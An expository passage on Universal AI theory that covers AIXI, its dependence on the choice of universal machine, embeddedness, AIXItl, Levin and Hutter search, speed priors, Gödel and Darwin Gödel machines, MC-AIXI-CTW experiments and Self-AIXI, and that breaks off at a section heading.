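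Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical research. This requirement is weak, since an algorithm can meet it even if its first useful answer takes longer than the age of the universe.

### An upper bound with no scale

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same mixture of environments to define a measure of intelligence:

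$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\nu$ is a computable environment, and $w_\nu$ is the environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments. $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

AIXI is claimed to perform best on average across environments. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, write that it doesn't earn the most reward in every environment, and that a specialised system may beat it on a particular set of tests. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model, because AIXI starts with no data. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the model's training method, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

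Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable policies can score as close to AIXI as one likes, even though AIXI itself is incomputable. One such policy looks up AIXI's first actions in a stored table. If later rewards count for less and less, a long enough table earns almost the full score. With four possible percepts, a table for 20 cycles needs about 370 billion entries, and no general method exists for filling them in. Still, the proof means that incomputability by itself doesn't hold machines near the human level, so any such limit has to come from a shortage of time, memory, energy or data.

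Defenders of AIXI compare it to other theories that came before any practical design. Hutter calls it a gold standard for practical programs to aim for and likens its place in AI to that of string theory in physics. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. But engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate, from two temperatures, the highest efficiency that any heat engine could reach, and then measure how far their own engine falls short. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a human's, so the theory establishes that there is an upper limit but not how far below it people are.

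AIXI's definition does not specify how to approximate it, and does not require an approximation to use human subgoals or rules of thumb. An approximation could consider fewer programs, look fewer cycles ahead or sample a few possible futures at random. Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, is still far too slow to run, but MC-AIXI-CTW, which does run, has learned to play simple games such as Pac-Man.

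### The choice of universal machine

All the weights in AIXI's formula depend on the universal machine $U$, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This matters little for prediction in the long run. A program written for one universal machine will run on any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that for a short sequence, some machine can always be found that predicts any given continuation. It proposes putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data so that the sequence is never short. The constant added by switching machines may be very large, however, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the error bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily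 large on any particular sequence.

AIXI has no such guarantee, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Someone predicting a sequence sees the next symbol whatever they predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out that it was wrong about the actions it avoids.

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. Their machine gives a large weight to one extra environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like the rest of AIXI's mixture. Once the agent departs from the policy, it gives zero reward forever. An agent that follows the policy never gets evidence against this environment, because everything it sees is equally likely whether or not it is in that environment.

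If the threat has ten times the weight of everything else, departing from the policy is worth at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, or about 0.09, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. If the policy is to predict only every third bit in a series correctly, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, whereas guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2.

One corollary in Leike and Hutter's paper is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Another implies that, for a suitable universal machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible. They also rebut an older argument for AIXI, which is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same is true of every other agent, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals.

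Excluding such machines as unnatural would require a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which nobody has found. Allowing only machines with short interpreters requires a reference machine for measuring the interpreters' length, and it may still not exclude the harmful ones. A machine that gives the threat a thousand times the weight of everything else needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary program. Forcing the agent to explore more would help, but an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

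Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but say it may still serve as a gold standard. Their universal machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one on purpose. But they show that unlimited computation is not enough for intelligent behaviour, because an agent also needs a prior that suits its world. Genewein and colleagues suggest getting one by training on as much data as possible from sources that interest people. A machine trained this way might share many human expectations about the world, even if it searched for plans in an entirely different way.

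### Software and the machine that runs it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) draws on Leike and Hutter's results to argue more broadly that calling software superintelligent has no definite meaning by itself. He writes an agent's performance informally as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it, and $f_3$ is the world in which it pursues its goals. The same software behaves differently under a different interpreter. Bennett calls the mistake of treating intelligence as a property of software alone computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

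Bennett proposes another upper bound, in which the agent is part of its environment from the start. In his account, the best learner adopts the least specific rule that still picks out the correct behaviour in its examples, and runs on hardware that can express such rules. Bennett says no real system can reach this bound, because their vocabularies are finite. He expects artificial general intelligence to be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

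Bennett is right that software has to be judged together with what runs it, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality already does this. Bennett's own bound also depends on his choice to treat all tasks as equally likely.

### An agent outside its own world

The programs AIXI considers describe its environment but leave out AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. A physical agent is part of the world it acts in. Its computations obey the same physics as everything else, and events in the world can damage or rewrite it. AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world, because it is incomputable and considers only computable environments. For the same reason,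 it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter show that an obvious repair, predicting the agent's actions along with its percepts, can fail even in an environment where each reward merely copies the action before it. For certain sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. Those sequences are incomputable and chosen to cause trouble, and it isn't known whether the agent would ever produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also find that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one solves the problem in every deterministic environment.

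Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller reply in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict their own future actions as well as what they will see. This requires the true universe to be among those they consider, a condition called the grain of truth. Ordinary AIXI fails this condition whenever the world contains an AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle can answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids contradictions like the one in Turing's proof. Two such agents can then predict each other consistently, even though each prediction has to take the other into account.

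Suppose two identical copies of an ideal agent must each cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a copy more whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that their agents would cooperate, because each takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Many decision theorists would reply that defecting is still rational, because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. So people disagree about which action is best even for an agent with unlimited computation.

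Reflective oracles also improve AIXI's computability. At least one such oracle is limit computable, so an AIXI that uses it has an anytime algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than any result proved for ordinary AIXI. The one serious limitation they name is that the agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would approach improving itself. A faster processor or a better algorithm might help a physical agent a great deal, but neither helps an agent that can already compute everything it needs.

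## AIXItl and Hutter search: finite programs too slow to run

AIXI needs unlimited computation, so an obvious fix is to consider only programs up to a certain length and run each for a limited time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes such an agent, called AIXItl after its limits on time (t) and length (l). AIXItl is computable, but each decision takes so long that it could run only in toy environments, if at all. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler method that Leonid Levin described in 1973.

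### Levin search

Finding the prime factors of a large number may be hard, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Levin search uses this difference by running every possible program in parallel and checking each output. A program's share of the computer's time halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. The search stops at the first output that passes the check.

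If a program of $\ell$ bits would find and check the factors in time $T$, Levin search takes at most $2^{\ell} \times T$. That is 12 days for a 20-bit program that needs one second, and 34 years for a 30-bit program that needs the same time. But nobody has to know the program in advance, and the factor $2^{\ell}$ stays the same however large the number being factored is. Up to a constant factor, Levin search is therefore as fast as the best program for any problem with a quick check.

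If P equals NP, computer scientists already have a polynomial-time method, Levin search, for finding a round trip of at most 500 kilometres whenever one exists. But it might be too slow for a dispatcher to use. If the best program were 60 bits long and took one second, Levin search could take 37 billion years.

Solutions to many problems can't be checked quickly. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, the kind of problem AIXI faces. No quick calculation shows whether a different action would have earned an agent more reward over its lifetime.

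### Claims backed by proofs

AIXItl uses proofs in place of the check. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a claim, which is a number for the future reward it expects to earn. AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim. A program that always claimed a million would win every time, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never claim too much. It works as follows:

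1. Before acting, write out every string of a fixed length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never claims more than its true value.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program hasn't finished by then, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and return to step 3.

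A program's true value is its expected future reward under AIXI's mixture of environments. No program can compute this exactly, but a program can prove a lower bound on it. If rewards are never negative, the program can run some of the environments for a limited time and count only the reward it finds there, since the rest can only add to the total.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length ($l$), time ($t$) and proof length ($l_P$, in bits). Each cycle takes on the order of $t \times 2^{l}$ steps. Before the first cycle, the search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps. The search typically takes many more steps than a cycle, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

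The guarantee is about claims, so AIXItl may still earn less than a program that acts well but can't justify its actions. AIXItl would choose a mediocre chess program with a proven claim of 0.2 over a strong one that can prove only a claim of 0.1. Hutter acknowledges this and adds that AIXItl may switch programs in the middle of a plan, and that continuing another player's chess game is usually very difficult.

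The comparison is also uneven because AIXItl takes about $2^{l}$ times as long as the programs it has to match, whereas Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality compares programs that run on the same machine. If l were 50 bits and each program ran for one second, a cycle would take 36 million years. A machine with that much time could use all of it to run one slower and better program.

Hutter sees some resemblance between AIXItl and human thinking. A person also considers several responses, estimates their consequences as well as time allows, and picks the best. But people don't consider every possible program or demand a rigorous proof of each estimate. Hutter writes that AIXItl is inferior to human thinking in computation time but not in the quality of its output. If some program outperforms humans, he expects AIXItl to do so too, after a delay he calls unfortunately very large.

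### Fifty bytes

The factor $2^{l}$ becomes unmanageable while the programs are still very short.

| Maximum length | Number of bit strings of that length | A similar number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | seconds in 12 days |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | seconds in 36 million years |
| 103 bits | about 10³¹ | operations by all computers in about two years, around 2001 |
| 400 bits | about 10¹²⁰ | operations by the observable universe since the Big Bang |

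The last two comparisons are estimates from Lloyd's 2002 paper *Computational capacity of the universe*. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of elementary operations a physical system can perform per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe over its whole history and concluded that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations, give or take a factor of ten or so.

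With l at 400 bits, AIXItl could need more steps than that to choose a single action, even if each program ran for only one step. Many of the 400-bit strings would have no proof, so AIXItl would not run them, but searching for proofs would take more steps than it saved.

Four hundred bits can hold 50 characters of plain text. The Python line `from logging.handlers import RotatingFileHandler` has 48 characters and only loads a standard tool for writing log files. Compression would make it shorter. A programming language could include a chess engine as a single short instruction, but then the language's designer would have done the hard part of the search. Even a computer a billion times as fast could handle programs only about 30 bits longer, which is less than four characters.

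None of this limits an agent to near-human ability. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and evolution produced it within Lloyd's limit by keeping and modifying variants that worked, rather than trying every possible genome. The factor $2^{l}$ comes from trying every program blindly, and other methods may find a capable program with much less computation.

### Within a factor of five

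Hutter's other algorithm, often called Hutter search, avoids multiplying the running time by $2^{\ell}$. The user supplies a program that solves a problem correctly but perhaps slowly. Hutter search spends 10% of its time going through proofs, looking for other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time. It spends another 10% working out those time limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. For any program $p$ that the search could find, the total time on input $x$ is at most

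$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is the proven limit on the program's running time, and $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the often short time needed to calculate that limit. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on the program but not on the input.

The standard method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows each takes about $2n^3$ steps, and researchers know methods whose running time grows more slowly. If an even faster method exists that nobody has discovered, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter search would take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables.

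The constant $c_p$ makes the search useless in practice. It is roughly $40 \times 2^{L+1} \times L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of only 400 bits would give about 10¹²⁷ steps, and a proof of 1,000 characters about 10²⁴⁰⁰. On any realistic input, the supplied program would finish long before the search found a better one. The user would get the same answer as from running that program directly, but could wait up to five times as long.

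Suppose one method takes $n^3$ steps and another takes $5n^2 + 10^{120}$. The second has the better asymptotic guarantee because it takes fewer steps once $n$ is large enough, but here $n$ must exceed about 10⁴⁰. A table with that many rows and columns would have 10⁸⁰ entries, about as many as there are protons and neutrons in the observable universe. Hutter warns that the usual notation for such guarantees can be severely misleading because it hides constants, even one as large as 10⁴². He still hopes that his method could be useful with care, as Levin search has been in some applications.

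A proof that an agent eventually does as well as any other is therefore weak evidence about what it could do on real hardware. Asymptotic proofs that a problem is hard need the same caution, because they don't establish how large an instance must be before it is hard to solve.

### A prior that penalises slow programs

In Solomonoff's mixture, a program's weight depends only on its length, even if the program takes a billion years to output its first symbol. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which also gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own:

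$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that outputs $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million) has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ (about a thousand). In Schmidhuber's version, length matters more, because each extra bit divides the weight by about four.

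This makes the mixture computable, because programs that haven't finished running can add only a limited amount of weight. The computer can stop once the remaining error is known to be small, which isn't possible with Solomonoff's mixture. If a polynomial-time program generates the data, both versions also learn quickly, with the number of wrong predictions growing only like the logarithm of the sequence's length.

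| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on computing time, any sequence | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Upper bound when a polynomial-time program generates the sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Proof that it predicts partly random data well | None known | Yes, if the probabilities are easy enough to estimate |

The polynomial time bound still contains Levin's factor. In the proof by Filan and colleagues, it appears as a constant of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program that generates the data. For a 200-bit program, this constant is again $2^{400}$.

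Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior on every sequence. The proof resembles Turing's. If such an algorithm existed, a second program could run it and always output the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. This second program would also run in polynomial time, so the algorithm should soon learn to predict its output, yet every prediction would be wrong.

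By the same argument, any predictor that can learn every sequence in such a class must use more computation than the programs that generate the sequences. An agent limited to a fixed amount of computation must therefore be bad at predicting some sequences that a program using a similar amount could generate. This is true of both brains and data centres, though the amounts are very different.

### Changing only after a proof

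AIXItl and Hutter search follow a fixed procedure even if it turns out to be wasteful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary learning algorithm for acting in the world and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and its goal, which takes into account the resources that computation uses. When the program finds a proof that a rewrite would be better than leaving the code alone, it makes the change.

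If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites. If making a small improvement now would prevent a much larger one that the present code would soon find, no proof can show that the small one is better. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and the search it started with. The machine could also replace a slow proof search with a faster one, which AIXItl can't do.

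A Gödel machine still has to find its first proof that a change to its own code would be an improvement. It uses a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, instead of listing proofs by length. This helps when a short program can write a long proof, but the search time still roughly doubles with each extra bit of program length. The machine also has to ignore changes that it can't prove are improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time or memory on many of the provable ones.

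Schmidhuber isn't troubled by the unprovable cases, since he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt useful changes without proof, by trying them out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, in practice, most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

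### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. At each step it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads the records of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score on a set of programming tasks.

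Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 steps on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also tried three simpler versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 to 60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
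| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered because some changes that initially lowered the score led to better agents later. Having the improved agents make the next changes also helped, which is some evidence that they had become better at improving themselves. On the same SWE-bench tasks, the final agent scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had verified, a human-designed agent that scored 51%.

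These gains are partly due to the starting agent, which the researchers deliberately kept simple. They also picked the best of many agents using the same tasks that produced the reported scores, which tends to inflate those scores. The final agent scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, up from the starting agent's 14.2% but below its own 38% on the smaller set. When the researchers switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% with the starting agent to 59.5% with the final one, but the Polyglot score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

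Without proofs, there was no guarantee that a change was beneficial. Only 51.3% of the agents from the SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing; the other changes broke the agent or left it unable to continue. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a change that raises the test score could introduce a security flaw that the tests don't measure. One SWE-bench run of 80 attempts took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. That is expensive, but Hutter search could not have found an improvement on any budget.

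Some of the system's discoveries would be familiar to a human programmer. It learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. This is only weak evidence that machines under pressure to save effort arrive at human methods, because the language model that wrote the changes had learned from human code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its language model or the rules for choosing agents from the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit how they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

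## MC-AIXI-CTW: an approximation that runs

AIXItl is too slow to run because it considers every program up to a certain length. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2010) built an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that considers a much narrower set of explanations and learns simple games on an ordinary workstation. Like AIXI, it learns with a weighted mixture and plans by looking ahead. But its mixture contains only simple statistical models of recent history, and its planner samples some of the possible futures, from a few hundred to 25,000 per decision in the experiments, instead of examining them all.

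### Predicting from the last few bits

The models in the mixture are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the bits just before it. One tree might always use the last bit, and also use the bit before that if the last one was a 1. A tree's depth, D, is the largest number of preceding bits it uses.

For each context, such as "the last bit was 0", a tree counts the bits that have followed. After $a$ ones and $b$ zeros, it estimates the probability of another 1 as

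$$\frac{a + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

In the string 1101, the estimate is 1/2 before the first bit, 3/4 before the second and 5/6 before the third. The third bit is a 0, so the estimate falls to 5/8 before the fourth. The added half keeps the estimate from reaching 0 or 1.

The agent isn't told which tree suits its environment, so it mixes the predictions of all of them, giving larger trees less initial weight. At depth 1 there are only two trees, and each starts with half the weight. The first uses no context, and the second uses the previous bit. Suppose the history is 0101010, with the first bit serving only as context. The first tree's prediction depends only on the totals, three 1s and three 0s, and it gives the six bits a probability of 5/1,024. The second tree has separate counts for each context, three 1s after a 0 and three 0s after a 1, and it gives the same bits a probability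 of 100/1,024. The second tree's share of the weight therefore rises from 1/2 to 20/21. It gives a probability of 7/8 that the next bit is 1, and the first tree gives 1/2, so the mixture gives 6/7.

There are 5 trees of depth 2 or less, 677 of depth 4 or less and about 2 × 10⁴⁵ of depth 8 or less. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96, and even at 32 the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Context tree weighting, a method that data compression researchers published in 1995, computes the exact mixture without listing them. It stores one full tree and calculates a probability at each branching point $n$:

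$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,K_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

$K_n$ is the probability of the bits seen in context $n$ if the context is not extended further back. $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the mixtures for the two contexts that extend $n$ by one earlier bit, 0 or 1. At the ends of the tree, $P_n$ equals $K_n$.

Multiplying the two sums saves work because it covers every combination of subtrees at once. At depth 2, each side of the first split has two possible subtrees, so the product covers four trees, and the option of not splitting makes five. Each new bit also has only one context, so it changes the numbers along a single path through the tree. At depth 32, that means updating 33 numbers.

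To use this in an agent, Veness and colleagues encoded actions, observations and rewards as bits. The trees use the agent's actions as context but don't predict them.

### Patterns the trees cannot represent

AIXI stores its entire history, and Hutter describes its memory as perfect. MC-AIXI-CTW's predictions depend on only about the last D bits. In the Pac-Man experiment, D was 96 and each cycle took 26 bits, so the agent predicted from less than four cycles of history.

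Suppose a bell rings once every 1,000 bits, and the sequence has a 1 when it rings and a 0 otherwise. Just before the bell rings, the last 96 bits are all 0, but they are also all 0 at 903 other points in the cycle. The best a tree of depth 96 can do is give the bell a probability of 1/904 at each of these 904 points. A short program with a counter would predict it exactly. A short program can also print the binary digits of pi, but no suffix tree of fixed depth can predict them all.

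Some patterns fit within the suffix tree's depth but take too long to learn. If the next bit always copies the bit 20 places back, the tree can't skip the 19 bits in between, so it needs a separate count for each of about a million contexts, and what it learns in one doesn't carry over to the others. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

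"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" proves that the agent's estimates of a policy's value converge to the correct ones if what happens next depends in a fixed way on a limited stretch of recent history and the trees are deep enough. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible over a long life, although the argument for this is, by the paper's own account, not completely rigorous.

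### Sampling the future

Even with a fast predictor, examining every possible future takes too long. Pac-Man has four actions and up to 65,536 observations, so planning four cycles ahead could mean examining about 5 × 10²¹ branches. At a billion branches a second, that would take 150,000 years.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action from a sample of these futures. Each simulation starts from the current situation. The search picks an action, draws a percept at random from the model's predictions, and repeats this until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. It adds that situation to its tree and takes random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average at every point along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

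The search tries every action once at each point in the tree. After that, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $h$ is the real history plus what the simulation has added, and $\hat{V}(ha)$ is the average reward from earlier simulations that took action $a$ at that point. Rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $m$ cycles remain, so the division puts the average on a common scale. $T(h)$ counts the simulations that reached this point, and $T(ha)$ counts those that then took action $a$. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets its weight.

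Suppose the search has tried action A 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6, and action B 10 times with an average of 0.5. If $C$ is 0.5, A scores about 0.71 and B about 0.84, so the search tries B. If B's average stays at 0.5, the search returns to A after 16 more tries. Most of the computation goes to promising actions, but the search still tries B enough to check whether its early average was too low.

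With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to those of a full search. With 500, the search will usually miss a one-in-10,000 disaster.

The short horizon also removes much of AIXI's reason to explore, because an agent that looks four cycles ahead places no value on information that becomes useful only after ten. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random part of the time. In Pac-Man, it acted at random almost all the time at first, and still half the time after about 69,000 cycles.

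### From small mazes to Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems without giving it the rules. In Tiger, for example, there is gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses one point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door.

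The table gives the resources the agent needed for optimal or near-optimal play. The last column shows its score with a simpler planner, which compares only the immediate actions and assumes random behaviour afterwards.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
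| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid, position hidden | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

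In poker, the best average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This averages exactly 0.25, but the player must risk a loss now for a sure win next time. The simpler planner did worse here and much worse on Extended Tiger. It did about as well on the other six problems, so those mostly test learning.

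The agent did at least as well as two other learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where the researchers compared them. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't run tic-tac-toe in reasonable time, because it had to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but needed up to two days for 50,000 cycles.

Pac-Man was far larger, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent had to find food in a maze while avoiding four ghosts, and it could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food and whatever was in a direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. It remembered less than four cycles and planned four ahead, so it had little information to act on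 in such a corridor. Its scores rose with both experience and the number of simulations, but nobody knows the best possible score, and the researchers didn't report a human score.

Some of these shortcuts resemble human thinking, since people also rely on recent events and look only a few steps ahead. But the agent ran 25,000 simulations for one decision in Tiger, whereas the people Vul and colleagues studied seemed to imagine one or a few possibilities. The agent also needed half a million cycles to play tic-tac-toe well against a random opponent. Most people need far fewer, partly because they already know what a game is.

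The agent is far below human ability overall, but only partly because it lacks computing power. A faster computer would improve its planning. Even with unlimited simulations, though, the agent could not predict the bell, because no tree in its mixture counts to 1,000.

### AIXI made practical, or a different agent

Veness and colleagues call MC-AIXI-CTW the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They chose its two working parts and combined them in the pattern of AIXI's formula. Like AIXI, it gives simpler models more weight. But an approximation should get closer to its ideal as its resources grow. More simulations bring MC-AIXI-CTW closer to an agent that plans perfectly with suffix trees, not to AIXI. Deeper trees would let it predict the bell, but no depth would let it predict all the digits of pi.

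The researchers suggest ways to widen the mixture. One is to let the trees branch on other questions about the history, such as whether 999 cycles have passed since the last bell. Someone would have to choose those questions, and the choice would contain much of the knowledge that AIXI is supposed to acquire by itself. It seems fairer to call MC-AIXI-CTW a different agent with the same structure as AIXI. Veness and colleagues partly agree, since they describe AIXI as a principle that defines optimal behaviour and can guide design.

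It is doubtful how much Universal AI theory has guided the design of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that modern AI is arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", and that practical algorithms that scale are still elusive.

Even with a better predictor, a planner that compares a hundred plans of equal value will pick the one it overestimates most if its estimates contain errors. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates how large the prediction errors can become when an agent's plans lead to some situations up to $\kappa$ times as often as they occurred in training. If the predictor falls short of the ideal mixture by $\eta$ bits on its training data, and the shortest program for the true environment has $K$ bits, the total squared error from the approximation can be on the order of $\kappa \times \eta \times 2^{K}$.

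With $\eta$ at a thousandth of a bit, $\kappa$ at 100 and $K$ at 10, this comes to about 100. The total squared error over 50 predictions can't exceed 100 anyway, so a very small training error may guarantee nothing about those predictions. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments reach this order of error. The agent's estimates of its reward can still be accurate if it rarely enters situations that the training data barely covered.

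### Predicting one's own actions

Most of MC-AIXI-CTW's computation goes into simulating futures. To make those simulations more useful on the cheese maze, Veness and colleagues trained a context tree to predict which actions the search would choose, and used its predictions in place of random actions. This significantly improved the agent's performance.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes this much further and drops the search. It learns a model of its environment, $\xi$, and a model of its own behaviour, $\zeta$. At history $h$ it chooses

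$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

$Q$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as it predicts it will. A chess player who worked this way would compare moves by how well she usually does after each one, without calculating sequences of moves. As her play improved, so would her predictions, which would lead to better moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this arguably describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

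An agent like this can get stuck in a habit. Suppose a large reward requires two unusual actions in a row. If the agent predicts that it will return to its habit after the first action, it sees no value in taking that action and never tries the second. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) cites the original proof that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, and adds that the agent must still explore enough. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI, at least for some universal machines.

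Kim and Lee (2026) report in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. They repair it by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that this modified agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible value, provided that its models include the true environment and its own policy.

### Doing without a model of the world

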